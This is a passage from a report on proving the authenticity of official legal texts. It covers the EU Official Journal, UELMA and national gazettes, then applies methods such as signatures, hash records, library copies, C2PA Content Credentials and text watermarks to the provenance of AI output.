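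The Court of Justice held that none of this made the regulation enforceable against people or companies in the Czech Republic, because no EU rule made online publication valid. The judges noted that member states that accepted electronic publication had laws setting out exactly when it was valid. To limit the disruption, the court did not require member states to reopen most decisions that were already final.

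Under the judgment, a text's official status is separate from anything a signature can prove. No one doubted the Czech text's origin or accuracy, and even a perfect digital signature would not have changed the outcome. The importer won this point because no rule had given the electronic version legal effect, but the Czech court still had to decide what happened to the fine.

Bobek (2007) described how awkward the printed system had become. The EU published its existing laws for the new member states in a special edition of the Official Journal, and anyone who needed to know when a volume had actually appeared had to write to the publications office. The publication date decides whether a rule could bind someone on a given day, so a properly dated electronic edition would have been more useful to courts than the paper one.

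The EU took five and a half years to produce an electronic edition of its official journal with legal force. According to the Publications Office of the EU's *Official Journal of the European Union*, the office commissioned a study of authenticity in 2007 and set up a task force to add a timestamp and an electronic signature during 2009. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 216/2013* (2013) cited Skoma-Lux and made the electronic edition the only authentic one from July 1, 2013. The regulation made the Publications Office responsible for guaranteeing the edition's authenticity and required free access for an unlimited period. Readers could still order a printed copy, but it no longer had legal value.

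Unlike UELMA, the regulation did not let the publisher choose whether to make the electronic text official. It ended print's official status at the same time, so nobody could avoid the work by relying on the paper edition. Reicherts (2014), in *The authentic e-Official Journal of the European Union*, called the authentic edition the "tip of the iceberg" of a much larger digital programme at the Publications Office.

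Print remained only as a fallback for days when the computers failed. EUR-Lex's *Official Journal* lists three such issues, dated December 20, 2013, July 25, 2014 and October 14, 2019. Under the 2013 regulation, the paper edition of these issues was the authentic one and the electronic copy that followed was for information only, although the Publications Office had produced both from the same authenticated files. The Council reversed this in 2024, and the electronic copies have been the authentic ones since March 14 of that year.

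According to EUR-Lex, the Publications Office has published each act as its own authentic Official Journal in PDF since October 2023. A reader who wants to check one regulation no longer needs a signed issue that also contains a dozen others.

### Writing the technology into the law

The 2013 regulation required the Publications Office to prove the authenticity of each issue with an advanced electronic signature, based on a qualified certificate and created with a secure device, under a 1999 directive. At the time, this was a sensible way to reassure readers who had relied on paper for sixty years.

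In July 2014, sixteen months after the Council adopted the regulation, the EU passed a new law on electronic identification that repealed the 1999 directive. The rule for the Official Journal still referred to the old directive. *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/2056* (2018) updated the reference and also allowed electronic seals, which are digital signatures that belong to an organisation rather than a person. The Council expected seals to speed up publication.

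By October 2019, ten months after that amendment, officials were discussing another. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2020)257* (2020) proposed more general wording, modelled on the French and Luxembourg rules for their own gazettes, so that the law would not need changing with every new method. The Commission considered the changes minor enough to skip an impact assessment, but they took three years and eight months to become law. Parltrack's *Official Journal of the EU* records the proposal in June 2020 and the European Parliament's consent in November 2023, by 626 votes to none with three abstentions. The Council adopted the regulation in February 2024.

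The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/741* (2024) names no signature technology in its operative rule. The electronic edition must appear under technical conditions that ensure its "authenticity, integrity and inalterability". The system for doing this must be documented on the EUR-Lex website, and readers must be able to verify authenticity easily. The preamble adds a standard of comparison: whatever means the Publications Office chooses should offer guarantees comparable to those of the qualified services that the earlier wording required. (The regulation also has rules for removing published information, which raise a separate question about versions.)

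In practice the technology stayed the same. The Commission had said that the new wording would not change the current options, and *CheckLex*, the EU Publications Office's online service for checking an issue of the Journal, still verifies a signature or seal. The new wording now lets the EU change methods without asking the Council and Parliament again.

The EU's new wording also made compliance harder to check. Anyone could test whether an issue carried the type of signature that the old rule named, but whether a system "ensures" authenticity is a matter of judgment, and the publisher is the first to judge it. The duty to document the system publicly partly makes up for this, since outside experts can examine and criticise the method. UELMA has had outcome-based wording from the start, with a vaguer requirement that publishers consider current standards. Its technical provisions have not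 needed the kind of repair that the EU's did, but this is weak evidence that they are better, because most of the states that enacted the act have not yet had to apply those provisions to their codes.

Lawmakers can decide how specifically to describe a technology separately from whether to require its use. The EU began with a binding duty and rigid technical wording, and every issue of the Journal got an official electronic edition while lawmakers corrected the wording twice. The American states began with flexible wording and left the duty optional. In these cases, the binding duty did far more to produce official texts, while the flexible wording mainly saved legislators time later.

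### Four national gazettes

National gazettes in Europe followed the same pattern, though their timing varied by two decades. Estonia's online gazette became the authoritative source of law on June 1, 2002. From 2006 it was the only official form for most new laws, and the last paper issue came out in May 2010. Estonia's early protection was weaker than that of the EU's signed files because the site relied on an encrypted connection between its server and the reader. That protects a text in transit, but a copy that the reader saves and passes on carries no proof that it is authentic.

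Austria made the electronic edition of its federal law gazette the authentic one in 2004. In June of that year, France gave the online edition of its *Journal officiel* the same legal value as the print edition, and it stopped printing at the end of 2015. France is the closest of the four to an American state that both prints and publishes online, but French law gave the online edition its status directly, while UELMA leaves that to the publisher.

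Germany made the electronic version of its federal gazette official only on January 1, 2023, after amending its constitution to settle that the gazette could be electronic. Germans had been able to read the gazette on screen for many years, as Czech importers could the customs rules, but only the printed issue was official.

The twenty-year delay between Estonia and Germany had little to do with the availability of signatures. Each country moved when its lawmakers chose to, and Estonia did so with weaker technical proof than others had. An electronic text can become official before or after it has strong technical proof.

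### What this predicts for voluntary AI provenance

Most AI provenance schemes work like UELMA's optional rule. A company can build support for Content Credentials into its products, or sign some of its model files, without committing to sign all its genuine output. Judging by the American record, expressions of support will spread well before such commitments do. About a quarter of the jurisdictions that enacted UELMA had an official online code thirteen years after the first enactment. That fraction is not a forecast for AI companies, whose incentives are different, but it is a good reason to distrust counts of members, pledges and supported products. The better measure is how many publishers have committed to signing everything of a given kind.

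A missing signature is informative only if the publisher has promised to sign everything. If a news agency promises that every picture it releases carries a signed record, an unsigned picture under its name is suspect. If it signs only when convenient, as Texas offered to do with its session laws, a valid signature still helps the few people who check it, but a missing one is not evidence against a picture. Signed records for pictures have spread slowly, which fits this prediction, but a scheme that eventually succeeds could also start slowly.

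UELMA's permanent duties were a deterrent even to governments, which expect to exist in a hundred years. An AI developer that replaces its models every few months will be even more reluctant to promise that people can check its old files indefinitely.

Some AI customers have a stronger interest in authentication than readers of statutes did. A bank choosing between two AI models can refuse the one whose files it cannot verify, whereas a state has no competitor that publishes the same law with better signatures. Model files also have no printed edition to serve as the official copy until the electronic one is authenticated. Voluntary signing should therefore spread most among model files that businesses buy or install, and least among pictures and text that people see for free, because that audience resembles the public that was content with unofficial statutes.

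Skoma-Lux suggests that a rule attaching a consequence to missing signatures could lead more people to sign pictures and text. In that case, the Czech authorities could not enforce a customs regulation against an importer because the EU had not yet published it in Czech in the required way. A valid signature has no comparable effect until someone with power over the outcome, such as a court or an insurer, gives it one. If courts refused unsigned police recordings, or insurers refused to pay claims based on unsigned photographs, the people who make these records would have an immediate reason to sign them.

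Lawmakers who impose a duty will have to choose between requiring a particular technology and requiring a result, a choice that already arises in labelling laws for AI output. The EU's experience favours requiring a result, because the signature rule it chose was out of date within sixteen months, and methods of marking AI output change faster than methods of signing PDFs. But the 2024 wording applies to one public office, which has a single gazette and no commercial reason to overstate how well readers can check it. If thousands of competing companies may each decide what counts as adequate marking, some will choose the cheapest method. Outcome-based rules for these companies need a published description of the method and a test, with a pass mark, that an outsider can run.

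## Ways to prove that a copy matches the official text

UELMA lets publishers choose how readers will check a copy of an official text. Suppose a legislature passes an act on appeals that contains the sentence "The court may extend time". A lawyer downloads the official PDF and emails it to a client, who prints it. A tenants' association pastes the text into its website, where somebody mistypes "may" as "shall". The website's readers will think the court must extend time.

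Publishers and libraries have used four methods that could confirm that the lawyer's copy matches the official text or show that the association's does not. A publisher can sign the file or keep a record for readers to check their copies against. An archive can vouch for the text it holds, and libraries with their own copies can compare them.

### Signing the file

In May 2007, GPO began a trial that offered the laws of the 110th Congress as signed PDFs while the older, unsigned collection stayed online (Russell and Priebe 2009, *Authentication on GPO Access*). In January 2008 it installed a system that signs PDFs automatically, which it first used for the president's budget that February. The signed laws left the trial stage in March 2008, and signed congressional bills followed in January 2009. GPO now signs every PDF on GovInfo.

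GPO signs each finished PDF in the name of the Superintendent of Documents. Its software stores the signature inside the file and adds a picture of an eagle with the words "Authenticated U.S. Government Information". When someone opens the file in Adobe Acrobat or Reader, the program checks the signature and the certificates behind it. In 2009 the chain of certificates ran from the Superintendent's certificate to GeoTrust, a commercial certificate authority, and then to Adobe's own root certificate, which Adobe's programs accept without further proof.

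A blue ribbon means that the certification is valid. A question mark means that the program could not determine whether it is valid, for instance because the computer was offline. If somebody has changed the file, a yellow warning sign appears. According to GPO, the reader can then use Adobe's program to view the version that GPO signed. Comparing the two versions reveals the change.

To sign a file, GPO needs certificates, a well-guarded key and software that fits its publishing routine. The reader needs only a free program and an internet connection, and doesn't have to trust whoever passed on the file. But the proof covers only the formats that the publisher signs. GPO also issued its first signed laws as plain text files, which it didn't sign.

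### Checking a copy against the publisher's record

Minnesota chose a method that adds nothing to the file. The Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Prototype for Authentication of Official Electronic Record and Pricing* (2012) describes a program that computes a SHA-256 hash of each PDF when the office publishes it and saves the hash in a database. To check a copy, a reader uploads it to the office's website. The server hashes the upload, compares the result with the saved hash and reports whether the file is "an authenticated PDF copy of this document". An encrypted connection stops anyone from altering the answer on its way to the reader.

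The office estimated 16 to 20 days of staff time to build the system, and it already owned the database and the server. Readers don't have to install anything, and the system doesn't depend on an outside company that could raise its price or close down. U.S. Open Data, a temporary organisation that had released free software for the same purpose, no longer existed by 2020, when the Texas State Library and Archives Commission was reviewing the options. Minnesota also keeps every PDF, so it can compute new hashes when better hash functions become available. But the office has to maintain its own code for as long as anyone might want to check a copy.

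Utah publishes hashes of its legal texts so that readers can check copies themselves. The Utah Division of Administrative Rules' *Utah Provides Authentication of Administrative Rules Publications* (2007) announced hashes for the state's rules six months after AALL's survey found that no state authenticated its online law. The legislature later published hashes for the statutes too. The Utah Legislature's *Code Archive* lists sixteen dated sets of files, from October 2018 to May 2026. To check a saved title of the code (a title covers one broad subject), a reader downloads a hashing program, runs it on the title and compares the result with the hash on the website.

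Utah uses MD5, an old hash function that the Ohio History Connection's *Managing Electronic Records* (2022) advises record keepers to avoid because malicious users can fake matches. The danger to the Utah Code is limited. The known practical attacks produce two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a forger would have to prepare both files and get the state to publish one of them. A stranger can't feasibly make a false version that matches a title Utah has already published. An employee or contractor might manage the attack, though, and switching to SHA-256 would prevent it with very little effort.

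Both states' hashes are unsigned, so an intruder who controls the website can replace a statute and its hash together.

The EU's CheckLex service looks much like Minnesota's but avoids this weakness. The reader uploads two files, the PDF of an act and a small companion file that contains an electronic seal. The Publications Office of the EU's *Official Journal Signature Policy* (2023) sets out how the office makes the seal:

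1. When every language version of an act is ready, software checks that none is missing and that their sizes are consistent. If something looks wrong, the process stops until a member of staff steps in.
2. The software hashes each language version and puts the hashes in a list.
3. The European Commission's signature system seals the list once, for all the languages together.
4. An independent provider adds a timestamp on the same day.

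CheckLex hashes the uploaded PDF, looks for the hash in the sealed list, verifies the seal, and confirms that the sealer had authority at the time on the timestamp. Other software that follows the same standard can do this too, so a reader can check an act without relying on the Publications Office's website. The seal works as a signature kept separate from the PDF, which leaves the PDF unchanged. However, someone who receives an act by email has to get the seal from EUR-Lex unless the sender attaches it.

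If the sealing system is unavailable, an official signs instead, and the software makes that person open at least three language versions first. When the system is working, nobody has to read anything at the sealing step. A false text that entered the workflow earlier would therefore get a valid seal unless it noticeably changed a file's size.

### Relying on the keeper

An archive offers a different kind of assurance, based on having controlled the text throughout. The Texas state archives vouch in this way for the official paper session laws, which readers can't take out of the search room. The evidence for a page is that it came from the Secretary of State, has stayed in the building since, and has never been left unsupervised with anyone who could change it. The archives restrict use of the fragile volumes from 1836 to 1884, but researchers can consult digital copies, relying on the archives'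 word that these match the originals.

GPO's policy allows libraries and other partners to host federal publications. GPO's *Permanent Public Access to the National Collection of U.S. Government Public Information* (2026) counts this content as "official", but GPO will not sign or authenticate it, so a reader who downloads a copy has only the host's reputation to rely on.

Readers need to do almost nothing technical with this method, but they must get the text from the keeper, and the keeper must control its staff and systems for as long as the text matters. A backup does not replace that control. GPO runs a second site that can take over within five minutes and holds nearly the same data as the first, which protects well against a fire. But a wrongful change to a document would reach the second site almost as quickly as a correct one, and GPO would have to notice it before restoring the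 right version from an older backup.

### Comparing independent copies

The printed system also relied on libraries that the publisher did not control. The GPO Office of Inspector General (2025) counted 1,097 depository libraries in January 2025, about 200 fewer than in 2002. These libraries can safeguard only what GPO prints, because GPO does not physically distribute online publications to them. GPO says this is why it took on the duty of permanent access itself. A reader who doubts a copy of a new law can no longer count on finding an independent copy in a nearby library.

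A group of libraries has rebuilt part of this arrangement with LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a preservation program at Stanford University. *Saving democracy* (Jacobs, Becker and Petrich, 2024) reports that the network for US government documents had been running for sixteen years, had included 36 libraries at various times, and held 13.6 terabytes. Each library's machine collects documents from GovInfo and stores its own copy. The machines compare their copies by a kind of vote.

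*Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* describes a vote in which a library's machine polls a random sample of the others about one part of the collection, roughly every three months. It sends each of them a random number. Each polled machine hashes that number together with its own copy and returns the result.

The toy digest from the first section, which adds up the letters of a text and keeps the remainder after division by 33, can illustrate a poll. Suppose nine libraries hold "The court may extend time", whose letters total 268, and a tenth library, which is running the poll, has a damaged copy with "shall" instead of "may", which totals 281. Each library adds the random number, 10, to its total. The nine libraries get 278, which leaves a remainder of 14, and the tenth gets 291, which leaves 27. All nine votes disagree with the tenth library's copy, which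 is more than the 80 percent in the paper's example of a landslide, so that library treats its copy as corrupt and replaces it. The next poll might use 20 as the random number, which would make the right answer 24, so a machine can't repeat its old answer. A real hash also mixes the random number into the whole text, so a machine needs the full file to reply.

An attacker who took over enough machines could win the votes. In *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003) simulated powerful attackers working over many years. Their design limits how fast votes can happen and includes checks for signs of intrusion, and the attackers had only a small chance of doing irrecoverable damage before being detected. These results come from simulations, but the idea is sound because slow voting gives the defenders time to respond.

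LOCKSS membership is cheap. LOCKSS's *Digital Federal Depository Library Program Frequently Asked Questions* lists a fee for outside libraries of at most $1,250 a year, about $1,500 for a new machine, and under an hour of technical staff time a month. The network protects texts from recall better than the printed system did, because LOCKSS libraries control their own copies, while depository libraries could not legally refuse a recall. The members listed in LOCKSS's *Digital Federal Depository Library Program* include two Canadian universities, over which US agencies have no authority.

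However, in 2024 the network had members in only 19 of the 50 states and covered 10 of the 46 regional depositories, the libraries with the strongest duty to keep everything. All of the copies come from GovInfo, so a change made there before the first collection would reach every library. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the government-documents network repairs disagreements from the original source where it can, so if the GovInfo file has changed, a repair might bring the change into the libraries. The votes compare the libraries' copies with each other, so they don't directly help a reader check a printout.

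### The emailed, printed and reposted act

The table assumes that the publisher and the libraries have applied all four methods to the act on appeals. The last column adds a case in which the publisher itself quietly replaces the official file with one that is worded differently.

| Method | Emailed PDF | Paper printout | Text pasted into a website | Publisher replaces the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
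| Signed file | Passes if unchanged | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Old and new files both pass |
| Publisher's hash record | Passes if unchanged | Nothing to check | Fails, even if every word is right | New file passes, old one may fail |
| Archive's copy | Reader compares the wording | Reader compares the wording | Comparison exposes "shall" | Exposed if the archive is independent |
| Copies in many libraries | Reader compares the wording | Reader compares the wording | Comparison exposes "shall" | Exposed if libraries collected the old file |

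Signatures and hashes work well for the lawyer's email. GPO confirms that readers can save and send a signed PDF without harming the signature. Neither method works for the printout or for the text on the association's website. A hash check would reject the web page, but it would also reject a perfectly typed copy of the act, so a failed check doesn't show whether the wording is wrong. Finding "shall" requires a person or a program to compare the wording with a copy that both sides accept. The association could save its readers most of this trouble by linking to the signed PDF.

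If the publisher changes the file, a signature has a use that is easy to overlook. Suppose one library kept the earlier PDF. Without a signature, the publisher could answer that the library's copy is faulty, and the library would need others to back it up. With a valid signature from the publisher on each version, a single old copy is enough to prove that the publisher issued both. Signed files and independent copies are therefore worth more together than separately, and the LOCKSS libraries hold GPO's signed PDFs. (A public log of everything signed would serve the same purpose, and is a matter for the discussion of versions.)

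### Proof in the file or in the institution

Specialists in digital preservation have argued for years about whether proof should come from the file or from the institution that keeps it. Gladney, in *Principles for Digital Preservation*, argues that most of the supposed difficulties come from underestimating what technology can do. *Trustworthy 100-Year Digital Objects* proposes packaging each document with a unique identifier and its provenance record, then sealing the package cryptographically. The keys used for the seals trace back to keys that trustworthy institutions publish and frequently change.

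The title of another paper in the same series, *Evidence After Every Witness is Dead*, comes close to stating the best argument for this side. In a hundred years, nobody who handled the document will be available to vouch for it, but a sealed package will still carry its evidence wherever it turns up, unlike a copy that has left an archive. Certifying archives does not solve this. A report by Norsk Regnesentral, a Norwegian research institute, records the complaint that certification is too expensive for most small repositories and doesn't show that the records inside them are trustworthy.

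*Le dilemme de la signature numérique* reports that the national archives of Canada, Australia and the United States had mixed feelings about whether to preserve digitally signed records. It attributes the disagreement to two ideas of authenticity. On the physical view, a record is authentic if its exact contents are unchanged. On the contextual view, its authenticity depends on where it came from, how it relates to other records, and who has looked after it. Foscarini (2008), writing for the InterPARES project, similarly finds that lawmakers and computer specialists share an understanding of authenticity fundamentally different from that of archivists.

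The archivists' best argument is that preserving a record can require changing its file. File formats go out of use, so an archive that wants people to read a record in fifty years will probably have to convert it, which breaks the signature. If authenticity depended on the exact file, keeping the record readable would destroy its authenticity. The certificates behind a signature also expire much sooner than most laws do.

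Jantz (2009) proposed a service that would combine digital signatures with archival theory to let scholars validate an object many years after it entered a repository. In the same journal, Wilson's *Letter to the Editor* (2009) objected to the suggestion that a digital certificate is enough to ensure authenticity.

The two positions are closer than they appear in this exchange. Gladney's seals ultimately depend on institutions that look after their keys. Archival theory has also changed. Workshop slides from Indonesia's national archives, ANRI (2021), describe how it once tied authenticity to procedures and unbroken custody, and how the InterPARES project then concluded that context alone could not support authenticity in the digital environment. GPO uses both approaches. Its policy, GPO (2020), requires hashes, signed PDFs, a record of custody for each document and a certified repository.

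The remaining dispute is mostly about how far a copy travels and how long it has to last. A signature is better evidence for a copy that travels far from its source soon after publication, while custody is better for a record that stays in one place and has to outlast its file format. Most readers of a new statute have the first kind of copy, as do nearly all the people who look at AI output.

### Photographs, AI answers and model files

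The best way to authenticate a model file is to sign a list of hashes, as the EU does for its Official Journal. Developers usually release a large model as several files, much as the Publications Office releases an act in many languages, and one signature can cover them all. The user's copy must match exactly, because a computer runs the files and nobody reads them. The program that loads the model can check this automatically. Conversion is the weak point, because users often compress a model to run it on a smaller computer, and the developer's signature no longer matches the result. Whoever converts the files therefore has to sign the new ones. Copies on independent download sites would add some protection against a developer who swaps files under an unchanged name.

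Signing suits a photograph only while the file stays intact, as it can between a photographer and a newsroom. Once a social media site has shrunk the picture, the signature can no longer verify it, much as it cannot verify the client's printout. The best method is then to compare the picture with an earlier copy, which is how reporters exposed the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest. News agencies could make this easier with a search tool that shows the reader the closest picture in their archive. The tool would not help with a stranger's photograph that has no earlier public copy, for which a signature made in the camera may be the only technical evidence of origin.

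The publisher's record is the natural way to check a copy of an AI answer. Each answer is produced once for one person, so no library has a second copy, but the company that runs the service usually stores the conversation. It could let the user share a link to the stored exchange, including the question, because a quoted answer can mislead without it. A lookup by exact hash would reject a single pasted sentence, so the company would need to search for the wording. Access would have to depend on the user's permission, since conversations, unlike statutes, are private.

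The company's record is much weaker evidence when the dispute is with the company, for example over harmful medical advice. The company could alter or delete the conversation, and nobody outside would have a copy to compare. A signed copy, given to the user with the answer, would protect against that, because the company could not later deny having issued those words. The case for providing signed copies is strongest for services that give medical, legal or financial advice.

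## How images, video and AI-written text are signed and marked

GPO's signature on a PDF shows that the file is the one GPO released, and for a statute that is usually enough. Someone looking at a news photograph also wants to know whether a camera or an AI system made it, and how editors changed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes an open standard for storing that history in signed records called Content Credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera to make them was a Leica in October 2023, and image generators and editing programs now attach them too.

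### A Content Credential, step by step

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded city hall with a camera that supports the standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification in its version 2.3 of December 2025, sets out what the camera does before it saves the file:

1. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, which the specification calls assertions. One must state whether the file is new or comes from an earlier file. Others can name the camera and lens, or hold a thumbnail of the picture.
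2. It computes a hash of the picture file and puts it in a further assertion. The hash leaves out the part of the file where the record will go, because a record can't contain a hash of itself.
3. It lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a short document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches the certificate that names the key's holder.
5. If it can reach a timestamping service, it obtains a timestamp for the signature.
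6. It stores the whole bundle, called a manifest, inside the picture file.

A checking program works through the same layers. If somebody paints out the water, the picture no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they replace that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they rewrite the claim, the signature fails. The EU protects the many language versions of the Official Journal in much the same way, with a sealed list of hashes.

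The claim has two lists of assertions, one for statements the signer makes itself and one for material the program only passed on, such as a caption somebody typed. The signer vouches only for the first list. If a camera leaves the location in the file's ordinary metadata, the signer is not vouching for it, even when the hash covers it. GPO's signature, by contrast, covers every word of a PDF in the same way.

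An AI image generator follows the same steps, except that its record names an AI system as the source. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a Content Credential as evidence "when present and silent when absent", because using the standard is voluntary and people can remove a record.

A video player shows the first seconds before the rest of the file arrives, so it cannot wait for a hash of the whole file. The signing software therefore cuts the video into pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until one value remains, which goes into the signed record. If a video has 1,024 pieces, the player can check any one of them with ten additional hashes. Version 2.3 also covers live broadcasts. The software signs and numbers each segment as it goes out, so a checker can detect if the segments are played out of order.

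### What happens when an editor crops the picture

The newspaper's picture editor opens the file in a program that supports the standard and crops it. The program checks the camera's manifest, makes the crop, and writes a second manifest with a hash of the new file and a list of what it did. It also adds an "ingredient" assertion that points to the camera's manifest, which normally stays in the file. A reader can then see a history of two steps. A picture that combines several others has several ingredients.

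The crop removes part of the original picture, so nobody can recompute the camera's hash from the published file. Under the specification, a checker therefore compares only the newest record with the picture. For the camera's record, the reader relies on the editing program's signed statement that the record passed its check when the program opened the file. The history before the latest step thus depends on something like an archive's custody, and a careless editing program can spoil it as a careless archive can. The newspaper can reduce this risk by keeping the camera's file, which still passes the original check.

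Sometimes an editor has good reason to remove part of the history, for instance a statement that reveals where a source lives. The specification allows this if the new record notes the removal, and the note shows what kind of information is missing. Programs may not remove the list of edits or the hash of the file. The list of edits may be incomplete, and version 2.3 recommends that each program declare whether its list is complete.

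If the White House's image-editing software had worked this way, the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest would have included a signed reference to the picture it was made from. But the staff who posted it could have used another program or deleted the record, so the standard is most useful when people want to disclose their edits.

### Watermarks and fingerprint lookup

The hash is the weak point when a website recompresses a picture. For example, a picture might have just four dots, with brightness values of 200, 50, 210 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 255. These add up to 500, so the toy digest from the first section, which is the remainder after division by 33, is 5. If recompression shifts the values to 201, 50, 209 and 41, no viewer would notice, but the total becomes 501, the digest becomes 6, and the check fails.

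A fingerprint is a value that software computes from how a picture looks, so that near copies get the same value. A simple one records a 1 for each pixel brighter than the picture's average and a 0 for the others. The original averages 125 and the recompressed copy averages 125.25, and both give 1, 0, 1, 0. A quite different picture with the values 190, 90, 170 and 60 gives the same result. Real fingerprints use many more measurements, which makes false matches much rarer. Still, a fingerprint that tolerates more changes also matches more wrong pictures.

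A publisher stores each image's fingerprint in a database with the signed record. Anyone with a copy of the image can compute its fingerprint and use it to find the record. The method adds nothing to the image, so it also works for photographs taken before the standard existed.

A watermark is a signal that software places in the content itself, for example by making many pixels slightly lighter or darker in a pattern that a detector can recognise. It can mark a picture as the output of a particular generator, or carry an identifier that leads to a stored record. On its own, a watermark is weaker proof than a signature because the reader has to trust the detector's result. In January 2026, The Intercept got two contradictory results from Google's SynthID detector for the arrest picture.

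C2PA uses both techniques to recover a missing signed record. If somebody strips the record from the flood picture but a copy of the record remains in an online repository, a program can read the watermark or compute the fingerprint and fetch that copy. The specification does not allow either technique to replace the hash, because a match shows only that the record probably belongs to the picture. In its assessment of possible harms, C2PA (2024) recommends that a person confirm each match. The thumbnail in the recovered record helps by giving that person an earlier, signed copy to compare with the picture.

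Combining signed records with watermarks has weaknesses of its own. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites security research in which attackers reattached records with altered statements, or made a picture match somebody else's record. The signed record and the watermark can also disagree without any attack. For example, an editing program may open an AI-generated picture, fail to look for a watermark, and sign a record that omits the AI system. The watermark then shows that the picture is AI-generated while the record does not, although both are technically valid. Such a disagreement is a reason to look for an earlier copy.

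### The April 2026 security analysis

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) is the first formal analysis of whether C2PA works against people who try to cheat it. It examines C2PA's specifications, several checking programs and the scheme for certifying products. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is at the US National Security Agency. They used formal methods, in which researchers describe a protocol as a precise model and have software search it for ways the parties could end up believing different things.

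The team found two security goals in the C2PA specification and added three that it considers essential for any such system. It concluded that C2PA met none of the five.

| Goal | Set by | Main reason the goal was unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers detect tampering with the record | C2PA | Checkers may accept records signed with a compromised key |
| Checkers detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers | C2PA | Checkers may accept records signed with a compromised key |
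| The signing device and the checker agree on the timestamp | The researchers | A checker can't tell whether a timestamp is the original one |
| All certified checkers agree about the same file | The researchers | Certified checkers gave contradictory results |
| Checkers detect a change anywhere in the file | The researchers | Some parts of the file can lie outside the hash |

Compromised keys undermine all five goals. When a key leaks or a device turns out to be insecure, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate to warn everyone to stop accepting it, but C2PA's specification does not require checkers to look for revocations. The researcher Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one certified checker still reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither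 mentioned the revocation.

Looking up a certificate online can reveal what somebody is viewing, and the C2PA specification rejects downloadable lists of all revoked certificates as too large and slow. It instead recommends that the camera fetch a notice of its certificate's status when it signs and attach that notice to the record. The researchers reply that downloadable lists protect privacy better than online lookups. They have the stronger case on security, because a notice attached at signing can't reflect a weakness discovered afterwards, as happened with the Nikon.

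The finding about uncovered parts of the file is more debatable. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left the location outside the hash, which lets people remove it later for privacy. The researchers changed the location in a signed picture, and a certified checker displayed the false location without a warning. C2PA never promised to protect such data, and under its specification the signer is not responsible for it. But someone who sees a location next to a valid record will reasonably, though wrongly, assume that the record covers it.

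Certification should catch faulty checkers. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes C2PA's certification programme as verifying that products and certificate authorities conform to the specification. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relied largely on companies' self-reports and that nobody examined the products' source code. They also found that an unchanged image file from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later.

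None of these problems breaks the underlying cryptography. C2PA (2025) stresses that its standard uses "established & battle-tested technologies", and the researchers agree about the cryptography but not about how the specification combines the parts. The Publications Office of the EU avoids several of these problems because it runs both the sealing system and the checker, whereas C2PA has to get the same result from camera makers, software companies and checkers with different owners.

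C2PA has responded most clearly by changing its specification. Golaszewski and colleagues, whose full study examined version 2.2, say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. In their summary, they report that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on Content Credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until C2PA fixes the remaining problems. That advice is sound where someone could gain by cheating. A newspaper that only wants to keep track of its own photographers' pictures faces much less risk and can already use the records for that.

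### Signing and marking AI-written text

A company that runs a chatbot knows things about an answer that outsiders can't establish, such as which model produced it, when, in reply to what request, and in exactly which words. It can put all of this in a signed statement and get an independent timestamp. That would prove the wording, but outsiders would still have to take the company's word for which model it used, because they can't see which model ran, and asking the same question again often produces a different answer.

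Existing methods work for AI answers delivered as documents. A PDF can carry both a Content Credential and an ordinary signature like GPO's. Plain text has no built-in place to hide a record, but version 2.3 of the C2PA specification provides a way to add one. Software converts each byte of the record into a variation selector, an invisible character that normally adjusts the appearance of the character before it, and puts these selectors after the visible text.

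The sentence "The court may extend time" has 25 characters, counting spaces. If its signed record takes up 5,000 bytes, the text will carry more than 5,000 invisible characters. Copying and pasting the whole passage can preserve them, unless a program removes them. The record contains a hash of the visible text, so changing "may" to "shall" or correcting a typo makes the check fail. The record sits at the end, so someone who copies only the first sentence of a long answer leaves it behind. Like a signed PDF, this method therefore protects a complete and unchanged passage.

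A text watermark has no separate record to lose, because the mark lies in the choice of words. In one common design, the model uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide its vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half before it chooses each word, and it leans towards the favoured half. Ordinary writing lands in the favoured half about half the time. Suppose the model does so 70 percent of the time. Someone who has the key can count the favoured words, $k$, in a text of $n$ words and work out how far the count lies above chance, in standard deviations:

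$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

In a watermarked answer of 200 words, about 140 are favoured, which gives a $z$ of 5.7 and practically rules out coincidence. In a sentence of 20 words, about 14 are favoured, but ordinary writing reaches 14 or more about 6 percent of the time. Accusing people on that evidence would often mean accusing the wrong ones.

Editing weakens the signal by more than the share of words changed. If somebody replaces a random half of the 200 words, the mark survives in only about a quarter of them, because the division depends on the preceding word and both words must be original. The expected count falls to 110, since 50 words are favoured 70 percent of the time and 150 only half the time. That gives a $z$ of 1.4, and ordinary writing scores at least that high about 9 percent of the time. A full paraphrase or a translation removes nearly all of the mark.

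A chatbot that quotes "The court may extend time" correctly can't vary the words, so the quotation can't carry a watermark. The closer an answer keeps to an official text, the fewer word choices are available to carry one.

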